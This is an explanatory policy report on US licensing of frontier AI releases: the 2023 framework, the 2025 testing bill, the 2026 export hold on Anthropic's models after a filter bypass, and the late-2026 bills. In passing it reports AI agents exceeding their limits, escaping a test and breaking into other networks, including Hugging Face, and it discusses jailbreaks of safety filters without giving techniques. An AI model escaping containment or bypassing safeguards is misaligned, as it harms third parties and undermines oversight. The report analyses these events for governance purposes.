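- Developers would disclose information about training data, accuracy and safety, and independent researchers would get the data they need to evaluate models.
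- A public database would record models and serious incidents.
- Consumers would learn when a company used AI to make decisions about them, and could ask for human review.

The database would help the oversight body discover its false approvals. Nothing comparable would reveal its false refusals.

The framework lacks several parts of a licensing law. It names GPT-4 as an example but gives no threshold, so a developer with a slightly weaker model could not tell whether it needed a licence. It does not specify how convincing the evidence of safety must be, how long a review may take, or what the outcome is if the authority reaches no decision. Although Altman, Marcus and Graham had all wanted an authority that could withdraw a licence or recall a product, the framework mentions neither power.

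The framework also has no appeal process. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that procedural due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes something away, would require the government to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Without that definition, a court could not easily decide what a refused applicant had lost or what kind of hearing it deserved.

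A two-page outline can leave these terms to later drafting, but they would determine how often the authority made each kind of mistake. Someone who supported the framework in 2023 therefore could not yet know whether it would produce a cautious or a lenient regulator.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had backed licensing soon after Altman did, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) quotes him calling the framework "a strong and positive step". The center, an advocacy group, urged Congress to pass the framework. It argued that companies could not reliably predict when a new model would acquire a dangerous skill, so the law should not leave risk management to their discretion.

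The group also tried to fill some of the gaps. It wanted numerical thresholds that the oversight body could adjust, because training would become more efficient each year and the same amount of computation would produce more capable models. Officials would examine a developer's safeguards, its protection against theft, and its tests for skills such as designing bioweapons or deceiving people. Developers could use a short form to get quick approval for systems that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as fraud detectors. The form would reduce delay for the systems that least need review, provided officials could recognise them without a long review.

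### Could a licence be enforced?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the most thorough objection, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They discuss licences to build models, a broader restriction than licences to release them, but much of their argument applies to both.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that malicious developers would ignore the law, so the government would have to find them. It could require data centres to report customers who used very large amounts of computing power. But as chips and algorithms improved, a dangerous model would need less computing power, and officials would have to watch more and more people. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, had cost less than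 $1 million to train.

That estimate assumes cheap computing. Falcon's training used 384 specialised chips for 60 days, about 553,000 chip-hours. That would cost about $800,000 at the lowest hourly price they give, $1.44, and about $2.3 million at the highest, $4.10. A great many organisations could afford either sum, so the argument still holds.

They accepted that a licence limited to the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought it would provide a few years' delay at most. That delay could still help defenders. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, for example, hospitals could use two years to repair them before criminals could train a similar model. The delay would help much less if nobody was preparing a defence. A release licence should therefore be judged partly by what defenders do with the extra time, which the 2023 framework did not discuss.

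Evasion also matters less to the case for a licence than it first appears. The unilateralist's curse describes well-meaning developers who misjudge a release, and large companies with customers and offices are unlikely to hide from a regulator. A licence could bind these companies even if it had no effect on criminals, but it would do nothing about a well-meaning developer in another country.

### A barrier to entry

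Narayanan and Kapoor's other main objection was that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies. If thousands of applications ran on the same model, one security flaw would expose all of them, and employers using that model might all reject the same applicant. A few companies would also gain great influence over what people could say and hear. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted more academics, companies and charities to build and evaluate advanced models because they believed a varied group would discover more of the risks.

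This objection and the one about enforcement could both be true. A rule that nobody can enforce would not force competitors out, but honest small companies might obey it and give up while criminals ignored it. That would be a particularly bad result, because the public would lose useful competition and keep much of the danger.

Altman's support for licensing made people suspicious of his motives. Reason (2023) argued that licensing favours large companies, which can afford the paperwork and can influence the requirements in ways that raise costs for newcomers. The magazine also argued that a general AI regulator would be especially tempting to influence because it could interfere in nearly every part of the economy.

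Altman had told the senators that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, with more freedom for start-ups and researchers. A high licensing threshold would achieve much of that. A company able to train a frontier model can probably afford to apply, and a small company using someone else's model would not need its own licence. But a growing rival would first need a licence just as it began to threaten the leaders, whose staff might already have spent years helping the authority write its tests.

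Concentration also weakens the unilateralist's curse, an effect its critics seldom mention. In the earlier example, the probability that at least one developer releases the harmful model is 0.578 with five developers but 0.29 with two. Altman made a related point when he told Booker that a small number of leading developers would be easier to watch. However, the probability that every developer wrongly holds back a good model is 0.025 with two developers, compared with about 0.0001 with five. And if the harmful model were released, more people would probably use it, because they would have fewer alternatives.

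Other critics wanted the government to learn about AI without deciding which models could be released. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that an AI "super-regulator" would overlap with the many agencies that already had authority over AI. It recommended incident reports and outside audits under government supervision, which would need far fewer new officials. It also questioned whether regulators could turn a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a test that everyone would apply the same way. This is a serious problem for any capability threshold, though auditors would face it too. Incident reports avoid it because they are filed after something has gone wrong, but for a pathogen that would be much too late.

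Brookings raised the opposite objection, that licensing alone would not be enough, especially if it covered only the most capable systems, because less capable ones could also do harm.

### The bill of 2025

Congress did not enact the framework. On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material that could include code, training data and model weights. Anyone who deployed such a system without complying, including by releasing it as an open-source model, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

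Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* fairly describes the bill as compulsory testing before a model reaches the market. The bill would ban deployment only by developers who fail to participate or to provide what the department requests. The department would send each developer a report on the risks it found, but release would not depend on a good report, so the bill would not create a release licence. A developer that cooperated fully could lawfully release its model even after receiving an alarming report.

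The bill gives officials no power to refuse a model for being dangerous, but they might still be able to delay its release for almost any reason. The bill doesn't define participation in the programme. If participation means joining, a developer could deploy its model before testing had finished. If it means completing the tests, the developer would have to wait, and the bill sets no deadline for the review. The Secretary of Energy could also keep requesting "necessary" material, and a developer that refused would lose the right to deploy, with no appeal provided in the bill.

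Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) similarly argues that although the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight of developers, its demands for information and its fines amount to a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into an active one. The review also notes that the bill provides no new money. With a small staff and no deadline, the programme could cause long delays even if nobody intended them.

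The bill defines the models it covers more precisely than the framework does, but gives the government much less power over them. It replaces the independent body with a department whose head serves in the president's cabinet, and it drops the conflict-of-interest rules. The department could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it. This requirement protects small developers from an agency trying to expand its authority, but it also makes the definition hard to update when more efficient training puts a dangerous model below the threshold.

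The senators deferred the question of a licence. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including standards, certification and licensing requirements based on its test results. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This order makes some sense because the department would learn how often advanced models were dangerous before it was given a veto, and the case for a veto depends heavily on that frequency. However, a very harmful model might appear during the years of study.

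The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. Two section headings in a much larger draft from Senator Blackburn's office match headings in the bill, so its testing programme may return as part of another law.

### OpenAI changes its position

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate again, before the Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". A senator asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasted this answer with his support for licensing two years earlier. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted a wider shift, with all four executives at the hearing urging a hands-off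 approach.

The question invited that answer, since few people would defend a process described as heavy-handed. Altman had also told Welch in 2023 that an agency might slow American companies and help China, but he treated this then as a danger to avoid when designing a licence. In 2025 he did not suggest that a better-designed licence might be acceptable. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi guesses that Altman was representing his business and adapting to the political mood. No new evidence of regulators' errors had appeared that would explain so large a change.

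OpenAI shifted its position again in September 2026, after its agents had broken out of their intended limits and accessed outside systems. On 2 September Altman called the government's voluntary review of Astra, the company's forthcoming model, a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). A week later the company said that voluntary commitments were not enough, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI wanted testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting for the most advanced systems. It also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support, and said a recent jump in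 capabilities had led it to reconsider.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, adds "pre-deployment evaluation gates" to the list. A gate could amount to a licence if a public authority judges the evaluation and a failure keeps the model off the market. If the developer or an assessor it hires judges the result, a private party still makes the release decision. The term could also mean only that an evaluation must take place, as in the senators' 2025 bill. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that the company endorsed no particular federal bill, and that Congress would still have to settle the thresholds and the evaluators' powers.

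## The US government's hold on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department took Anthropic's two newest models off the market for 18 days, although no statute required approval to release them. Officials used an export power that Congress had created with other products in mind. The episode is the closest the United States has come to letting one public authority decide whether a frontier model may stay on sale.

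### From the executive order to the launch

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary scheme for early government access. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get early access to these models.

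The White House order states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence for new models, so this clause limits only that section. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already hold under other laws, including the Commerce Department's control over exports.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out other weaknesses. The order does not define a covered frontier model and relies on money that agencies already have. A short review might also miss some risks.

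On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block requests for help with hacking or sensitive biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered a model of this class too disruptive to release to more than a handful of organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

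Much therefore depended on Fable 5's filters. Someone who got past all of them would have had something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic set the filters to refuse many harmless requests as a margin for error. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic's staff attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help, but Anthropic warned that somebody probably would eventually.

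### Eighteen days

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company would need an individual licence "until further notice" before giving any foreign national access to either model, according to the extract News Times (2026) carried from a Bloomberg report. The requirement applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

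Lutnick's letter did not bar Americans from using the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone late that evening, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was and about what had happened before the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described a grave vulnerability. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that, according to Sacks, officials had asked Anthropic to repair or withdraw the model and the company had refused. Anthropic said it had received only spoken evidence of a narrow flaw, and that other companies' models could already do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to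 do. Rozenshtein notes that the company might also have seen the order as retaliation, because it was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court.

On 14 June security researchers published an open letter asking the government to reconsider. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepts in its statement *On Fable and Export Controls* that countries may regulate their companies but asks for a more transparent process. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June.

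On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Organisations that defend American critical infrastructure could then use it again, while Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who had access, since they could check a short list of organisations but not the general public.

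Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to hunt for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to assist in writing standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). It also promised officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

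### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department can require a licence for goods, software and technology that leave the country. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this through published rules, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Rozenshtein, the June 2026 hold was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

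Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds the letter relied on. The first is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation covering items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk in the letter, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

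Anthropic's customers never received a copy of either model, which made the use of export law hard to justify. They sent questions over the internet and got answers back, while the weights stayed on the servers. Tech Policy Press points out that traditional export controls are based on the movement of an item from one country to another. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS did not yet have this power.

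The law is clearer about foreign employees, because it treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein considers the model weights the best fit for export controls. However, controlling the weights would affect Anthropic's foreign staff but not ordinary users, and it might shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

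The government could also have treated the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks, so an answer that helped someone attack a network might qualify. But a ban on all foreign use would then make sense only if the filters failed to stop such answers, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they did.

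In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless gives the case for the government's reading. Export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and a frontier model, like many products on the control lists, has both civilian and military uses. This is a reasonable argument for some kind of control, but it does not explain why the order covered every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown sees a factual basis for the fear about military intelligence but no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide requirement.

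One customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. Once Lutnick withdrew the controls, a court had much less reason to decide that question.

### The missing parts of a licence

Lutnick's letter literally created a licensing requirement. Anthropic could apply for a licence but had to make the case for access, and foreigners could not use the models until officials agreed. The arrangement lacked most other parts of a licensing system.

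The government had published no criteria for deciding when a flaw justified a hold. Anthropic argued that if one narrow way around a safeguard justified a hold, developers could release almost nothing, because nobody yet knows how to make a model immune to such techniques. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the four House members asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all to the same standard. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. A published standard would have required officials to restrict those models too or explain why they were different.

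The letter cited the risk of diversion as its legal ground, but Anthropic says it included no specific details of the concern. A developer without those details has to guess what to fix. FDA officials, by contrast, must choose from reasons listed in the statute and explain in writing what is wrong with a drug.

There was also no deadline for review. The requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it in another letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Because the default was no foreign access, officials could keep both models offline indefinitely by doing nothing. The House members asked how long a decision would take, what would persuade the department to lift the requirement, and who would decide.

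The government also had not announced how a company could appeal. In August, five senators were still asking about notice, the chance to submit technical evidence, and reconsideration or appeal.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter ordering the hold had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Ordinary export licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy Departments for review. The Commerce Department could therefore block the models alone, while an application to use them might have needed the agreement of several departments, which makes false refusals more likely, as any added veto does.

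### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 and had been showing it to the government for about a month. On 24 June Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later OpenAI released it to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had not expected officials to approve each customer. Altman told employees in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026).

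OpenAI said that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, companies and people who defend computer networks. The company accepted the process as the surest way to a wider release within weeks. It said GPT-5.6 was better at helping people find and repair software flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. Officials did not publish their own assessment, so outsiders again had only the developer's account.

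Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described the limits as voluntary, in contrast to the order against Anthropic. But OpenAI received the government's request less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost its two newest products in one evening. In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler made the threat fairly explicit, saying companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

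On 8 July Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that OpenAI could release the model widely. CAISI had done further tests, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. This process was much more like a licence review than the hold on Anthropic's models was, because a specialist office tested GPT-5.6 before most people could use it. It also resembled the limited first release Marcus had suggested in 2023.

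But choosing which customers get access to a model gives officials another kind of power. A bank or software company that gets a better model several weeks before its competitors may benefit considerably, and the companies left out had no published rule to appeal to.

### A voluntary framework backed by a threat

The government now had something close to de facto licensing, in which firms needed approval in practice although no statute created a licence. The executive order's framework was supposed to make the process more regular. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed open questions, including how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary.

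Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not reveal what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House did invite AI companies to review the text, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the public still could not read it.

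On 13 October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The framework was still unpublished. Conner's open questions include which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Americans could lose a useful independent check, since the British institute had helped test Fable 5 before its launch. (A separate voluntary accord deals with companies' internal controls and outside auditors, which signatories agreed to hire by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).)

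Keeping a cyber test secret is reasonable, because developers could train their models to pass a published test and criminals might learn from it what to attempt. Officials could still publish a deadline, the name of the deciding office and the appeals process without helping attackers.

Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, asked for much of this in a letter of 3 August, which the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published. They complained that the government's decisions were opaque and unpredictable, but they did not want it to leave developers alone. In July OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's network, and the senators wrote that the government could not be "passive" about such capabilities.

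In their letter, the senators asked the administration nine questions. They wanted to know how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a repairable weakness or from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, and whether officials would treat developers with similar models alike. They also asked what law allowed officials to demand changes informally, with an export control as the implied penalty, and how the government recorded those demands. Without records, neither a court nor a later Congress could easily find out what a developer had agreed to or why.

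The senators also warned that customers who could not rely on American models would turn to Chinese ones. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after 12 June, which is weak evidence because share prices rise for many reasons. The worry itself is more convincing, because a company that builds a customer service system or a medical tool on a model needs to know that the model will still be available next month. An 18-day interruption gives it a good reason to keep an alternative ready. The senators' solution was a statutory framework, which several bills later in the year tried to provide.

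### Who should judge a technical question

The writer Dean Ball, who was more sympathetic to the administration, reached some of the same conclusions. In mid-June he announced that he was joining OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, according to The Free Press. In *Leviathan Waking*, a Hyperdimensional essay written a few days after the order, he recalls thinking from the start that the executive order created de facto licensing. He saw the hold as confirmation, and told frontier developers that in practice they now needed the government's explicit approval.

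Ball recognized that the hold fit poorly with official policy. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 a week after an order that disclaimed licensing, and nearly two months before agencies had to finish the voluntary framework. The company was formally free to release the model, but he thought it had been naive to do so without clear approval, given its bad relations with the administration. That would mean a developer has to consider its political standing as well as whether a release would do more good than harm.

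Ball's main objection was that politicians had made a technical decision. He thinks politics deals fairly well with questions of fairness, such as whether a company may secretly give some users worse answers. But to judge how severe a jailbreak is, someone has to work out what it makes possible and compare it with others. Senior officials who had little technical background and already disliked the company had tried to do this in a few days.

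In the earlier models, haste and inexperience add noise to an authority's judgement, while hostility adds bias. A bias against one developer is harder to detect than a general bias towards refusal, because the authority's decisions may look balanced on average. Such a bias can also let a competitor release an equally dangerous model.

Ball wants Congress to pass a law that constrains both the industry and the government. Elected politicians would decide questions such as how much catastrophic risk to tolerate, and private bodies under public supervision would compete to develop the tests. Competition might improve the tests, but if developers can choose their examiners, it might also tempt the private bodies to be lenient. The public supervisor would still need enough expertise to notice such leniency.

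### A correct stop or a false refusal

Anthropic's evidence suggests that the hold was a false refusal. The company tested eight other models, including some much less capable ones, and says that all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. If so, attackers could easily get elsewhere anything the hold denied them. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

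All of this comes from Anthropic, which wanted its products back, and the government has not published an evaluation to compare it with. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and named CAISI as the office that does such assessments. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that CAISI thought well of the original safeguards. CAISI may have formed that opinion only after 12 June, or Lutnick may have acted despite it. A dated copy of CAISI's findings would show which explanation is right.

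The government's best argument is that the gap in Fable 5's filters might have been the first of several, whatever the particular result in Amazon's report. Because the two models were the same underneath, a wider gap would have given the public a tool that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. On 12 June officials may not have known how far the problem went. If there was a serious chance of a wave of attacks on hospitals and power companies, a fortnight without one product was a small sacrifice to avoid it. A sensible precaution can still turn out to be a false refusal, but that would be much more forgivable than a decision made out of spite.

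The government's change of course does not show who was right either. Officials who had correctly stopped a dangerous model would have let it return once Anthropic improved the filter, but so would officials who had overreacted and wanted to retreat without admitting a mistake. Lutnick's reference to the risks "now presented" suggests that the risks had changed, but he had reason to put it that way in either case.

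The harm done by the hold is also uncertain. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use its older models or a competitor's, so for 18 days they lost only the advantage of Fable 5 over the next best model. That loss was probably very small for someone drafting letters but might have been large for a security team searching for flaws before criminals found them, though nobody has published an estimate.

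The case shows that a single authority can stop a model quickly and reverse the decision quickly. The government acted three days after the launch and reversed itself within three weeks. It acted quickly partly because it skipped the steps that a licensing law would require, and it could stop the models only because they ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. The quick reversal came from private negotiations with a large company that could assign staff to the problem and get the attention of Congress. A small developer under the same order might have waited much longer.

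The hold is a poor test of whether a licence cures the unilateralist's curse, because it initially bound only one developer. In the earlier example, if officials always stopped one particular developer out of five, the probability that somebody released the harmful model would fall only from 0.578 to 0.499. Stopping two would reduce it to 0.40, and a regulator that judged all five would reduce it to about 0.09.

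The four House members had offered in June to hear the government's case in a classified meeting if necessary. They could have asked there for the test results on Fable 5 and comparable models. Someone outside the administration could then have judged whether the hold was justified, without the public learning how to get past a safeguard.

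## The licensing bills of late 2026

The hold on Anthropic's models showed that officials could keep a frontier model off the market without a licensing law. Between September and December 2026, members of Congress drafted several bills that would give such decisions a statutory basis. Few would create a release licence, and most would let a developer release a model unless an official or a judge intervened.

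### An application under the MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act around the start of December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it a "full-on licensing regime" in *The strongest AI bills yet*, because developers would need approval to release any advanced model. They think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that the law should require every company to have them (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

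Under this bill, Larkspur, the hypothetical developer whose cyber filters failed on day 40, would need approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department to release its model. An independent verification organisation would test the model. If the regulator did nothing, Larkspur would have to wait, unless the statute counted a missed deadline as consent.

Hashim and colleagues describe the bill only in outline. How strict such a licence would be depends on its other terms, and these vary widely among the year's other bills.

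Whether Larkspur has to apply depends on a threshold. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the Office of Rep. Trahan explains that the count includes any later substantial modification. The AI Kill Switch Act uses dollar thresholds instead. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the computing for training must have cost over $100 million, and an operator offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. That revenue test suits a power to shut down a popular product, but in a release licence it would exempt every new model, because none has any revenue before it goes on sale.

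Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would use developers' finances to help determine who is covered. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft covers developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion. It would not cover a smaller company that trained an equally capable model cheaply.

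Legislators also disagree about who should run the tests. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on outside organisations. According to MeriTalk, Representative Josh Gottheimer argued in November that such organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. Clearances matter because the NSA's cyber tests are classified.

The standard for approval could range from "no unacceptable danger" to a list of specific harms. Anthropic's draft has one of the narrowest standards. It would let the government stop a model only over a foreseeable, imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The likelihood that a model would help someone injure 40 people would not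 be grounds for stopping it.

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the NSA up to 60 days to review Larkspur's model, and something close to a veto during that time. The agency would examine the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. If it recommended better filters, Larkspur generally could not deploy the model until it had installed them. If the NSA missed its deadline, Larkspur could go ahead. The same review would apply after any substantial modification.

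A Senate draft would let a refused applicant go to court. A developer that ignored the law would face penalties, but large companies could afford some of them. Under the Kill Switch Act, fines reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day, so it could pay even the higher fine and keep its product running. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* lists prison sentences of up to 20 years for certain people who recklessly break the law, along with forfeiture of assets and loss of the company's authorisation to operate.

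### Who decides under each bill

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the strongest rival to Schiff's bill. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties.

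Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require developers to disclose more and undergo audits, and would let officials issue corrective orders or block a dangerous model. It sets no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the July version, describes it as "a visibility bill at heart", though with an emergency authority attached.

Senator Mark Warner's bill would create a multi-member AI Safety Board and require access to a model 45 days before its release, though that access would not by itself include the power to block the release.

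Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a further draft in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of its terms. Developers would owe a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, or who would run the tests.

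| Bill | Who decides on a release | Default | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | No release without approval | Introduced around the start of December |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | The developer, unless the Commerce regulator intervenes | Release | On 4 December, still without its former Republican co-author |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | The developer, within federal standards, unless the Commerce Secretary blocks the model | Release if the model meets the standards | Discussion draft, early December |
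| AI Safety Board bill (Warner) | The developer, after 45 days of government access | Release | Cruz blocked it on 29 September |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | The developer, unless the government blocks the model; a federal court can hear a challenge | Release | No published text on 14 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | No training or release without permission | In committee; Sanders plans to revive it in January |

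The default for unreviewed models matters most when an authority has more applications than it can handle. In the earlier example of five developers, suppose officials review only half the models. If unreviewed models may go on sale, the harmful release goes ahead with probability 0.34 and the public loses the good one with probability 0.08. If unreviewed models have to wait, those probabilities are 0.05 and 0.58. If the authority reviewed every model to the same standard, they would be 0.09 and 0.16 under either default.

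However, officials who must justify stepping in would probably use a different standard. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the bill's emergency authority as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Suppose officials with such a power block a model only if they estimate its value at below −1. They would miss the harmful release in the example half the time, so it would go ahead with probability 0.29, but they would block the good one with probability only 0.02. If a developer tried to release a far worse model, with a value of −3, officials would miss it with probability 0.02. An emergency power is therefore a reasonable defence against disasters, but it would let through many releases that do moderate harm.

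### The breach at Hugging Face

No version of a release licence covers what a developer does with a model before releasing it. In July 2026, an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation that prompted the models to attempt advanced hacking, and one of those models was unreleased. A licensing office would have had no application to refuse, since nobody was trying to release anything.

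Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but the bill would not have covered it, as Broadband Breakfast points out. The bill counts only incidents that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that an operator offers to third parties. (Red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses.) Excluding tests is sensible, because testers routinely provoke bad behaviour and nobody needs a report each time they succeed. A better exclusion would stop applying once an agent enters someone else's network, because the purpose of the test makes no difference to the network's owner.

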